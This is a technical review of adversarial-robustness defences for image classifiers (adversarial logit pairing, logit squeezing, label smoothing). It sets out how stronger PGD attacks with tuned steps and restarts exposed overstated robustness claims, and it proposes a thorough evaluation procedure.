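Robust accuracy is defined without regard to how long an attack takes, so a model that only slows attacks down can look more robust in a table of results than it is. An attack of 1,000 steps takes 50 times as much computation as one of 20, but a white-box attacker can do all of it in private before presenting the image. Slow convergence would matter if the attacker could send the network only a few queries, but the 27.9% claim did not assume that limit.

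The plots are weaker evidence than the attack. They suggest why the attack progressed slowly, but a bumpy loss surface doesn't prove that a network is fragile. Mosbach and colleagues later plotted the loss of an MNIST network trained with ALP and found that it often had a local maximum at the clean image, which makes gradient attacks very difficult. The network still kept most of its accuracy under their strongest attack, which used 10,000 random restarts.

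### Two objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ALP departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues because it trains on clean images as well as attacked ones and, on ImageNet, uses targeted attacks to make the attacked ones.

Of the two, the use of targeted attacks is the larger departure in theory. The change $\delta_t$ that most reduces the loss on a target class $t$ need not be the one that most increases the loss on the correct class $y$, which is what the min-max problem asks for. All that one can say in general is that

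$$L(\theta, x + \delta_t, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Training on $\delta_t$ therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the worst-case loss itself can stay high. A network might learn to resist every attempt to make it classify a tabby as a fire engine, yet still be easily led to classify it as another breed of cat. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the inner maximum, but it does not apply to $\delta_t$, which was not chosen to reach that maximum.

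Adding clean images is less of a departure, because the mixed objective of M-PGD still contains the whole inner maximum. It only gives extra weight to the unaltered image, which the attacker could already use. This may use some of the network's capacity for clean accuracy, but many users would want that trade.

The released network, however, had not been trained on mixed batches. Mosbach and colleagues state that its classification loss covered only clean images, so its objective was roughly

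$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left\| z(x) - z(x + \delta_t) \right\|_2^2 \right].$$

The released model's training used attacked images only in the pairing term. This could work in principle, because an attacker who can move the logit vector by at most a distance $d$ can change the gap between any two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. An image with logits $(5, 2, 1)$ has a gap of 3 between its top two logits, so it keeps its class as long as $d$ is below about 2.12. But the guarantee requires the distance to be small for every permitted change to the image, and training only made it small for the changes that a short targeted attack found.

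Mosbach and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and their results allow a rough test of both objections. The table shows four networks trained adversarially without a pairing term, using attacks that were either untargeted or aimed at the least likely class. The last two columns give accuracy under a targeted attack of 400 steps with 100 restarts, again with a limit of 16/255.

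| Share of attacked images in training | Training attack | Clean | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Untargeted | 54.7% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Half | Least likely target | 46.3% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| All | Untargeted | 19.6% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| All | Least likely target | 41.2% | 16.3% | 21.8% |

Mosbach and colleagues say their additional experiments confirm the hypothesis that training with untargeted attacks leads to better robustness. It did when batches mixed clean and attacked images, by 8.5 points under one test and 2.2 under the other. When all the training images were attacked, the untargeted version did worse under both tests. The objection to training on clean images also got only partial support, because leaving them out helped with targeted training attacks but hurt with untargeted ones.

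The third row comes closest to Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, and its clean accuracy of 19.6% suggests that the network could hardly fit its training data. A limit of 16/255 is large, and an untargeted attack can always aim for the most similar of the other 199 classes. So the theoretical objection to targeted attacks may be right, but the theoretically correct alternative may be too hard to train. With a single network per row and 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two mean little, but the larger ones are well outside sampling error.

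Neither objection by itself explains an accuracy of 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues also trained Tiny ImageNet networks from scratch on clean images plus the pairing term, as was done for the released ImageNet network. Under the random-target attack, these networks kept less than 1% accuracy when the training attack aimed at the least likely class, and 1.4% when it was untargeted. Every network in the table did far better. On this dataset, at least, leaving attacked images out of the classification loss seems to have done the most damage.

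### The reply, and the models that stayed private

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the network that Engstrom and colleagues had attacked, but replied that the figures in their own paper came from other models, which they had not released.

This is a real limit on what the attack established. The 27.9% belonged to an InceptionV3 network and the 30.2% to a ResNet-101, whereas the network that fell to 0.6% was a ResNet-50. The paper recommended combining the pairing term with mixed batches, and the released network had gone without them. Strictly speaking, Engstrom and colleagues refuted the robustness of one ALP network trained by a weaker recipe, and the two headline figures have never faced an independent test on the networks that produced them. (The misattributed 1.5% baseline in their table makes no difference to this, because the attack did not depend on it.)

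A second released network did no better. It was pretrained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, again with clean images, the pairing term and least likely targets. Mosbach and colleagues measured its accuracy at 31.8% under ten steps of PGD, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% with 100 restarts. The 31.8% figure is similar to those in the ALP paper, which also used a ten-step attack.

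That makes it hard to trust the robustness reported for the unreleased networks. Kannan and colleagues had published no results for longer attacks on them, and a short attack had greatly overstated the robustness of both networks that outsiders could examine. Mixed batches probably made the unreleased networks more robust, so there is no good reason to assume that they would also have dropped to 0.6%. But 27.9% was only an upper bound, and after July 2018 it was reasonable to treat it as a loose one. Outsiders could not easily check it by training a replacement, since one InceptionV3 run had taken roughly 320 processor-days. Mosbach and colleagues did test ALP with mixed batches, but on smaller datasets.

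### No public correction

Kannan and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or withdrawal, and their preprint's abstract still claims the improvement to 27.9%. Later statements by team members are indirect. One of them, the April 2020 note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, credits Xie and colleagues, not the ALP paper, with the scaling to ImageNet.

Kurakin also co-wrote *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a chapter about a 2018 contest on Tiny ImageNet between defences and attacks that had access only to a network's final decision. The organisers included an ALP-trained ResNet-50 among the baselines in a development kit released on 18 July 2018. The winning defences clearly outperformed it under the contest's black-box rules, and kept a small part of that advantage when the organisers later ran white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues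 remark that some of their baselines had been state of the art before the contest. The contest results neither support nor undermine the 27.9% figure, because the contest scored a defence by the size of the smallest change that fooled it, not by its accuracy at a fixed limit.

Other researchers soon treated the ImageNet question as settled. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) write that ALP was not robust on ImageNet against white-box attacks with many steps. An attack on one clean-trained network can't support that claim about the method in general, though the claim was a sensible working assumption. Summers and Dinneen add that nobody had refuted the improvements on smaller datasets, where they still found an improvement themselves with attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

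## A wider re-evaluation on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues had attacked a single ImageNet network. Later in 2018, at a NeurIPS workshop, Mosbach and colleagues presented tests of ALP, CLP and logit squeezing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained ALP with the mixed batches that Kannan and colleagues had recommended. CLP and logit squeezing lost nearly all their apparent robustness. ALP kept a small advantage over adversarial training in some settings but not others.

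### The networks and the attack

Kannan and colleagues had not released any CLP or squeezing networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the training images as Kannan and colleagues had done. They used LeNet on MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet. For comparison, they trained other networks using standard training, adversarial training or ALP, and also tested the released ALP network for Tiny ImageNet. The perturbation limit was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and targeted on Tiny ImageNet.

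Many papers at the time relied on PGD with its default settings. Mosbach and colleagues started with the same 40-step attack as Kannan and colleagues on MNIST, and used ten steps of 2/255 on the other two datasets. They then strengthened the attack in two stages.

1. They ran PGD with many combinations of step size and number of steps, and drew a heat map of the accuracy under each. Their tuned attack took 200 steps of 50/255 on MNIST and 400 steps of 4/255 on the other datasets.
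2. They repeated the tuned attack from new random starting points, up to 10,000 times per image on MNIST and 100 times on the other datasets.

The code in *evaluating logit pairing methods* counts an image as robust only if the attack fails on every restart. On MNIST the full attack takes two million gradient steps per image, compared with 40 for the default.

A step of 50/255 is almost two-thirds of the limit, but a large step can help because small ones can leave an attack stuck. In the made-up example with the loss $L(s) = 0.1s + 0.3\sin s$ and a limit of 16, steps of 2 never got past $s = 2$. Steps of 6 go from 0 to 6, then to 12 and on to the limit, because the slope happens to be upward at each of these points. Steps of 10 get stuck moving back and forth between 0 and 10. It is hard to tell in advance which size will work, so an attacker has to try several.

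### Why restarts matter

The same example also shows how restarts can help an attack. With steps of 2, the attack reaches the highest losses only if it starts above about $s = 10.7$. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between $-16$ and $16$, that happens one time in six. A researcher who runs the attack once will usually conclude, wrongly, that the loss can't go much higher.

More generally, if a share $q$ of the starting points leads to an error, the chance that at least one of $r$ independent restarts finds an error is

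$$1 - (1 - q)^r .$$

Suppose one starting point in a thousand leads to an error. A single run then finds the error 0.1% of the time, 100 restarts find it 9.5% of the time, and 10,000 restarts almost always find it.

To see how much the starting point mattered, Mosbach and colleagues took individual MNIST images, attacked the CLP network 10,000 times on each, and plotted histograms of the final losses. For some images, the attack reached a high loss only from a good starting point.

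Each histogram has a line at a loss of $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30. An error is certain above this loss because the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so the other nine classes share more than 0.9 and at least one of them must have more than 0.1. Errors can also happen at lower losses. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4 and one wrong class has 0.6, the loss is only 0.92. Some restarts to the left of the line may therefore have succeeded too.

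The CLP network therefore lacks the tight clustering of final losses that had made PGD trustworthy on Mądry and colleagues' networks.

### The collapse of CLP and logit squeezing

The next table gives the accuracy of the CLP and squeezing networks at each stage of the attack. It also includes networks adversarially trained on half-clean, half-attacked batches without a logit penalty. On Tiny ImageNet, the test attack targeted a random class, while the attack used in adversarial training targeted the least likely class.

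| Dataset and training | Clean | Default attack | Tuned, one start | Tuned, all restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, half adversarial | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
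| Tiny ImageNet, CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half adversarial | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |

On MNIST, logit squeezing's accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, with roughly half of the drop due to better step settings and half to restarts. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by only 7.4 points under the same attack.

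The CIFAR-10 results are more worrying for anyone who relies on default settings, because the default attack ranked the methods in the wrong order as well as overstating their accuracies. Under that attack, squeezing had the highest accuracy of all the networks Mosbach and colleagues trained, ahead of adversarial training and every version of ALP. Under the strongest attack, only CLP and the normally trained network did worse than squeezing.

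Even the little robustness that remains on Tiny ImageNet may come from the evaluation code, which draws each random target from all the classes and does not appear to exclude the correct one. If the correct class is included, the attack pushes about one image in 200 towards its own class, which would explain the normally trained network's 0.4% accuracy. When the attack targeted the least likely class instead, accuracy fell to 0.0% for both CLP and squeezing.

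Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack from Uesato and colleagues that estimates the slope of the loss from many random probes. On MNIST it reduced the accuracy of squeezing to 54.1%, lower than default PGD did, though a single run of tuned PGD lowered accuracy further. By Athalye and colleagues' criteria, SPSA beating default PGD is a sign of gradient masking. But SPSA also beat default PGD by two or three points on the adversarially trained MNIST networks, so this sign is not conclusive without such a comparison.

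The CLP and squeezing networks were reproductions, which leaves the results open to objection. Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% for squeezing on MNIST, but the reproduction reached only 70.6% under the same default attack. The original network may have been better trained, but it would have to be fundamentally different to avoid such a collapse, and nobody outside the original team could test it. Mosbach and colleagues did not test SVHN, so the 39.1% that Kannan and colleagues reported there for CLP has not strictly been refuted, though it would be odd to rely on it after the results on three other datasets.

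A later attack reached similar results with much less computation. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the gradient-free random search included in AutoAttack, reports that a single run of at most 20,000 queries reduced the accuracy of the same MNIST networks to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for squeezing. PGD with 10,000 restarts had left squeezing with 5.0%. On CIFAR-10, the random search left squeezing with 7.2% accuracy, so PGD with restarts remained the stronger attack there. Avoiding gradients does not guarantee success, since SignHunter, another black-box method in the same comparison, left both MNIST networks with more than 60% accuracy.

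Some researchers still hoped to replace adversarial training with logit penalties. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) claimed that aggressive use of either technique, combined with Gaussian noise, could match or exceed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it reported about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. The attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the collapse at 16/255 does not directly contradict these results.

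Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST results are easier to compare. One of their squeezing networks used a penalty weight of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, as Mosbach and colleagues did. It kept 72.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, close to the reproduction's 70.6% under its own 40-step attack. The two penalties may not be scaled in the same way, but I expect a tuned attack with restarts would remove most of the 72.4% too.

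### What ALP adds to adversarial training

ALP was much more robust than CLP and squeezing. The next table compares adversarially trained networks with and without the pairing term under the strongest attack, again with random targets on Tiny ImageNet. The pairing weight was 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and training attack | Attacked share of batch | Robust, without ALP | Robust, with ALP | Clean, without ALP | Clean, with ALP |
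|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Half | 88.2% | 89.9% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, untargeted | All | 88.0% | 85.7% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Half | 7.3% | 10.5% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | All | 6.7% | 6.4% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, least likely target | Half | 9.4% | 13.5% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, least likely target | All | 16.3% | 16.5% | 41.2% | 37.0% |
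| Tiny ImageNet, untargeted | Half | 17.9% | 20.1% | 54.7% | 37.4% |

With half-adversarial batches, pairing raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points in every case. With fully adversarial batches, it barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on MNIST. The pattern was the same on Tiny ImageNet when the attack targeted the least likely class. Pairing raised accuracy by 4.1 and 6.7 points for the two networks trained on half-adversarial batches and lowered it by 2.1 points for the one trained on fully adversarial batches.

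The default attack would have hidden this contrast on the two smaller datasets, because pairing appeared to add 1.4 points to fully adversarial training on MNIST and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 under that attack. Both gains disappeared under the strongest attack.

Mosbach and colleagues do not explain why the composition of the batch matters. Perhaps mixed batches let a network treat clean and attacked images differently, which leaves a gap between their logits for the pairing term to close. This gap may be smaller in a network whose classification loss uses only attacked images. Measuring the distance between clean and attacked logits in each network would be a simple check, but they do not report it.

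The gains are much smaller than the sevenfold improvement that Kannan and colleagues reported on ImageNet. The closest comparison here is Tiny ImageNet with half-adversarial batches and targeted training attacks, where pairing raised accuracy under attack by a factor of about 1.4. Switching to fully adversarial batches without pairing raised it more, from 9.4% to 16.3%.

Mosbach and colleagues also trained ALP networks with only clean images in the classification loss, as in the ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues had attacked. On MNIST this reached 88.9%, 0.7 points above adversarial training. (The paper's text gives the gain as 1.7 points, but that figure matches the half-adversarial ALP network.) On CIFAR-10 it reached 10.7%, the best result on that dataset. On Tiny ImageNet it gave almost no robustness. A network can therefore gain robustness without attacked images in its classification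 loss, but it's unclear why this fails on the harder dataset.

The released Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under attacks with random targets and from 38.3% to 4.2% under attacks with least likely targets. Its clean accuracy of 72.0% was by far the highest on the dataset.

### The cost in clean accuracy

On MNIST, pairing reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 with half-adversarial batches, it reduced clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.2. On Tiny ImageNet with fully adversarial training, it reduced clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.2.

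In the appendix results, adding ALP to half-adversarial training with untargeted attacks produced the study's most robust Tiny ImageNet network, under both random and least likely targets. Accuracy under attack rose by 2.2 or 6.7 points, depending on the target, but clean accuracy fell by 17.3 points, from 54.7% to 37.4%. A smaller pairing weight might have given a better balance, but the published tables include only one weight per dataset. They also include no Tiny ImageNet network that combines ALP with fully adversarial, untargeted training, so the comparison between half and fully adversarial batches on that dataset relies on targeted training.

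### Whether the remaining gain is real

Each test used 1,000 images. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about one percentage point for the accuracies in the ALP table. For a difference between two networks it is about 1.4 points if their errors are independent. By that measure, the MNIST changes of $+1.7$ and $-2.3$ could easily be noise, while the half-adversarial gains on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet with targeted training are between 2.5 and 3 standard errors. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons are probably somewhat more precise than this, because the code uses the same random selection of images for every network, and an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for another.

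Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, since the tables include no averages over repeated runs. For ALP with clean classification and least likely targets on Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues report two sets of results, with clean accuracies of 53.5% and 51.5%, and accuracies under the default attack of 17.2% and 12.2%. If these come from two runs of the same recipe, accuracy under the default attack can vary by five points by chance, which is more than ALP gained on half-adversarial batches under random-target attacks. Both accuracies fell below 1% under the strongest attack, so the two results don't suggest similar variation in those figures, which matter most.

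Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 results is that the limit of 16/255 is twice the usual one, and no method worked well at that size. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a robust accuracy of 10%, because no attack could change its answer and each class makes up a tenth of the test images. ALP's 10.5% barely exceeds that, and adversarial training's 7.3% is below it. The gain of 3.2 points may be statistically real, but we can infer little from it about how ALP would perform at 8/255, where adversarial training is useful.

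Gradient masking, the problem that undermined CLP and squeezing, may also affect ALP. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether ALP's remaining advantage is robustness or only a more distorted loss surface that their attack had not fully overcome. The MNIST results give some reason to suspect masking. Restarts lowered the fully adversarial ALP network's accuracy by 8.1 points, from 93.8% to 85.7%, but lowered that of its counterpart without pairing by only 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10, masking is a less likely explanation because restarts made little difference to ALP and the loss surfaces of the network with clean classification looked suitable for gradient attacks. However, the accuracies there are so low that the question hardly matters.

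The MNIST attack was probably close to the strongest possible against plain adversarial training. It left the fully adversarial network with 88.0% accuracy. *Square Attack* reports that the best white-box attack known at the time left 88.13% on the public network of Mądry and colleagues, a different network trained in much the same way. There is no comparable result for the ALP networks.

### A test that others can reuse

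Mosbach and colleagues recommend testing any new defence with an exhaustive search over PGD's settings and many restarts. Their experiments and the later black-box results together suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose a fixed set of test images, and train a baseline that differs from the defence only in the component under test. For ALP, this means the same share of attacked images in each batch.
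2. Run PGD over a grid of step sizes and step counts on both networks. Include steps that are large relative to the limit, and extend the grid if the lowest accuracy lies at its edge.
3. Repeat the best setting from new random starts, and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. If the attack is targeted, decide whether to keep the target fixed. Mosbach and colleagues kept it fixed, while trying a new class at each restart would give the attacker more chances.
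4. Plot accuracy against the number of restarts. If it is still falling at the end, the true robust accuracy may be well below the last figure.
5. Run a gradient-free attack such as AutoAttack's random search, and combine its successes with those of PGD.

Tuning the attack on the test images is legitimate here because an adversarial example is a real error no matter how the attacker found it. Tuning a classifier on its test set, by contrast, can make it look better than it is.

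These attacks take a lot of computation. *Evaluating logit pairing methods* acknowledges this and invites others to use the published networks to develop faster ones. It makes sense to run the random search early, since 20,000 queries per image take far less computation than two million gradient steps, and to keep the restarts for the images that survive it. Even then, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the squeezing network on MNIST, nearly half of the images that still looked robust after 10,000 restarts of a tuned attack were in fact vulnerable.

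## How much of the effect comes from smaller logits

Shrinking a network's logits lowers ALP's pairing term, as it does the penalties in CLP and logit squeezing. Summers and Dinneen asked how much of ALP's benefit comes from this shrinkage and how much from making the clean and attacked outputs agree.

### The scale argument

Suppose that training can multiply all of a network's logits by a common factor $\gamma$. The squared distance for one pair of images then becomes

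$$\left\| \gamma z(x) - \gamma z(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2^2 = \gamma^2 \left\| z(x) - z(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2^2 .$$

The derivative of the pairing term with respect to the logit scale $\gamma$ is $2\gamma \left\| z(x) - z(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2^2$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is positive and the two logit vectors differ. Gradient descent on the pairing term alone would therefore keep shrinking the logits towards zero. The cross-entropy terms counteract this, because a network needs some spread in its logits to favour the correct class.

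The next table applies the argument to the earlier example, where the clean logits are $(5, 2, 1)$, the attacked logits are $(3, 4, 1)$, and the first class is correct. The pairing weight is 0.5. Halving both vectors cuts the squared distance between them from 8 to 2.

| Scale $\gamma$ | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, attacked | Weighted pairing term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 1.349 | 4.000 | 5.415 |
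| 1/2 | 0.306 | 1.104 | 1.000 | 2.410 |
| 1/4 | 0.610 | 1.061 | 0.250 | 1.921 |
| 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.000 | 2.197 |

Halving the logits barely changes the sum of the two cross-entropies, because the network becomes less confident in its right answer on the clean image, which raises the loss, and in its wrong answer on the attacked image, which lowers it. At a quarter of the original scale, the total loss is almost two-thirds lower. Scaling the logits changes neither predicted class, so the attack still succeeds. Some later versions of the pairing term normalise the logits to remove this shortcut.

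Summers and Dinneen reach the same conclusion by looking at the direction of each update. In the example, the pairing term raises the attacked image's score for the correct class and lowers its score for the second class. The cross-entropy on the attacked image already does both, and they say the adversarial training loss is typically about ten times as large as the pairing loss. Pairing mainly adds the opposite effect on the clean image, lowering its score for the correct class and raising its scores for the wrong ones. Label smoothing has a similar effect.

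### Separating size from agreement

To check that ALP shrinks logits, Summers and Dinneen trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. The variance of the logits on clean test images was 8.31 with adversarial training and 4.02 with ALP. Multiplying every logit by about 0.7 would produce the same reduction.

Because the shrinkage could still have been a harmless side effect, they added squeezing to adversarial training at several strengths and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD. At the best strength, squeezing recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement over adversarial training. Adding squeezing to ALP itself lowered accuracy at every strength, which makes sense if ALP already shrinks the logits enough. They therefore attributed roughly half of ALP's improvement to smaller logits.

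That fraction is a loose estimate because squeezing may help for different reasons than smaller logits do within ALP, and because the total improvement was small. Their other figures imply that ALP was about 3.7 points ahead of adversarial training under this attack, so half is around two points. A ten-step attack also can't show whether those two points come from robustness or from adversarial examples being harder to find.

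They also tried to separate the two effects in the loss itself. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|z - \tilde{z}\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 - 2\, z^\top \tilde{z} + \|\tilde{z}\|_2^2 ,$$

which for the example is $30 - 48 + 26 = 8$. The first and last terms penalise size, and Summers and Dinneen assign the pairing effect to the middle one. This split isn't clean, since the middle term on its own rewards larger logits: doubling both vectors takes it from $-48$ to $-192$. They replaced it with the cross-entropy between the two softmax distributions, which has only a mild effect on size, and gave the size penalties their own weight. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose 1.9 points above ALP. They report no result for the new pairing term without the size penalties, which would have been the most direct measure of what pairing does by itself.

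### When shrinking helps

Multiplying a network's logits by a constant changes none of its decisions, so it can't make the network more robust. A size penalty can only help if training responds to it in some other way. Shafahi and colleagues describe what that would have to be with a linear approximation. If the logits changed linearly with the pixels, the smallest per-pixel change that makes class $j$ overtake the correct class $y$ would be

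$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\left\| \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \right\|_1} .$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct class, and the denominator is the rate at which an attacker can reduce that lead. Halving every logit halves both, so their ratio stays the same. To raise the ratio by shrinking logits, a penalty has to reduce the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training does this. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the related point that robustness requires either large margins between logits or logits that change slowly with the input.

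For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the approximation predicted 54.97% accuracy, close to the 56.22% measured under a one-step attack. On MNIST, where the permitted changes are much larger, the prediction was far too low, at 56.73% compared with a measured 95.25%.

Shrinking the logits did not by itself make networks robust in Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST experiments. A network trained with label smoothing alone had 99.36% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 raised accuracy under attack to 76.81%. In their plots, smoothing alone reduced the numerator and the denominator together, while smoothing with noise reduced the denominator far more. Logit squeezing without noise also scored 0.00% under attack, but that network is a poor test because its clean accuracy was only 64.14%.

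### How small logits weaken an attack on cross-entropy

Very large logits can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish. Small logits cause a different problem, which is visible in the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x z_i .$$

The attack lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. With logits $(5, 2, 1)$, the wrong classes have probabilities of 0.047 and 0.017, so the attack pushes mainly towards the first of them. Dividing the logits by ten makes these probabilities 0.307 and 0.278, so the attack pushes towards both wrong classes almost equally, although reaching either one would be enough. With 10 or 100 classes, the push is divided among even more wrong classes.

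Label smoothing produces this situation by design. If the smoothed target gives the correct class a probability of $1 - s$ and divides $s$ equally among the other $K - 1$ classes, the network matches it exactly when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

$$\log \frac{(1-s)(K-1)}{s} .$$

For $s = 0.75$ and ten classes this is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Summers and Dinneen measured a range of about 1.2 in such a network, compared with about 20 without smoothing. The target also makes all the wrong logits equal, so near a well-fitted image an attacker can learn little from the cross-entropy about which wrong class to aim for. The loss may also be nearly flat there. This does not shorten PGD's steps, but the gradient's signs can then depend on tiny local variations that soon reverse.

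A margin attack avoids much of this by maximising

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y ,$$

often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient involves only the correct class and the current runner-up, with equal weights at any scale. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on models trained for robustness to per-pixel changes. Their best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. The margin's value still grows with the logits, so in principle an extreme scale could cause trouble, which their DLR loss avoids.

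Other checks deal with scale more directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the logits by a constant (10 in one version) while constructing the attack, without changing the model. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes this attack among its tests for gradient masking. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses differences of logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the classifier does not change FAB's output.

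### Smoothing and squeezing under stronger attacks

Shafahi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD. The first three networks in the table were trained without adversarial examples. Noise is given as a standard deviation on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
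| Label smoothing, noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Label smoothing, noise 40, longer training | 86.12% | 46.82% | 19.27% |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The first smoothed network looks eight points more robust than the adversarially trained one under the cross-entropy attack, but is six points less robust under the margin attack. Switching from the cross-entropy to the margin attack cuts the second smoothed network's accuracy by more than half, while the adversarially trained network gains a point. Evaluators need both attacks because neither is always stronger. One smoothed MNIST network had 83.60% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 85.39% under the margin attack.

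Squeezing held up when the attack switched to a margin loss, but accuracy fell as the attack ran longer, from 49.73% at 20 steps to 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the network is less robust than an adversarially trained one against the longer attacks, so their claim to match or exceed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 holds only for shorter ones. Separately, nine restarts of the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. They did not combine restarts with the long margin attack. In their own tests, Mosbach and colleagues defeated squeezing by combining restarts with strong attack settings.

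Summers and Dinneen tested label smoothing without noise. They also tested a combined method that adds mild smoothing and blended training images to their separated pairing loss. The results below are for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, including for ALP and the combined method, used only attacked images.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
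| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 41.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.4% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Label smoothing mostly delayed the attack. It did worse on other datasets, with 1.3% accuracy on SVHN and 0.2% on CIFAR-100 after only 20 steps. Summers and Dinneen still recommend it against transferred attacks, where its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 60.8% when they increased the number of steps from 10 to 1,000.

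ALP's accuracy barely changed between 20 and 1,000 steps of PGD, but the gradient-free SPSA attack reduced its lead over adversarial training from 3.1 points to 0.7. Summers and Dinneen infer that ALP and the combined method probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD cannot detect. They also conclude that a real gain remains, but the evidence for it is weak because they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, where the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.6 points. They report no PGD attack on the margin, which would have been an easy way to find out more.

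### A logit-variance penalty in 2026

Size penalties have continued to appear in defences that avoid adversarial training. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, propose a theory linking adversarial examples to false statements by language models, and test its image side with two changes to training. The first, ConjMask, finds the pixels where the product of pixel value and loss gradient is largest and blends them with random noise. It applies only to images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The second, LogitReg, penalises the variance of the logits within each image:

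$$\mathrm{VarC}(z) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left( z_j - \bar{z} \right)^2, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j .$$

The penalty is 2.89 for the logits $(5, 2, 1)$ and falls to 0.72 when they are halved, so it still encourages smaller logits. Unlike the penalty in ordinary logit squeezing, it doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit.

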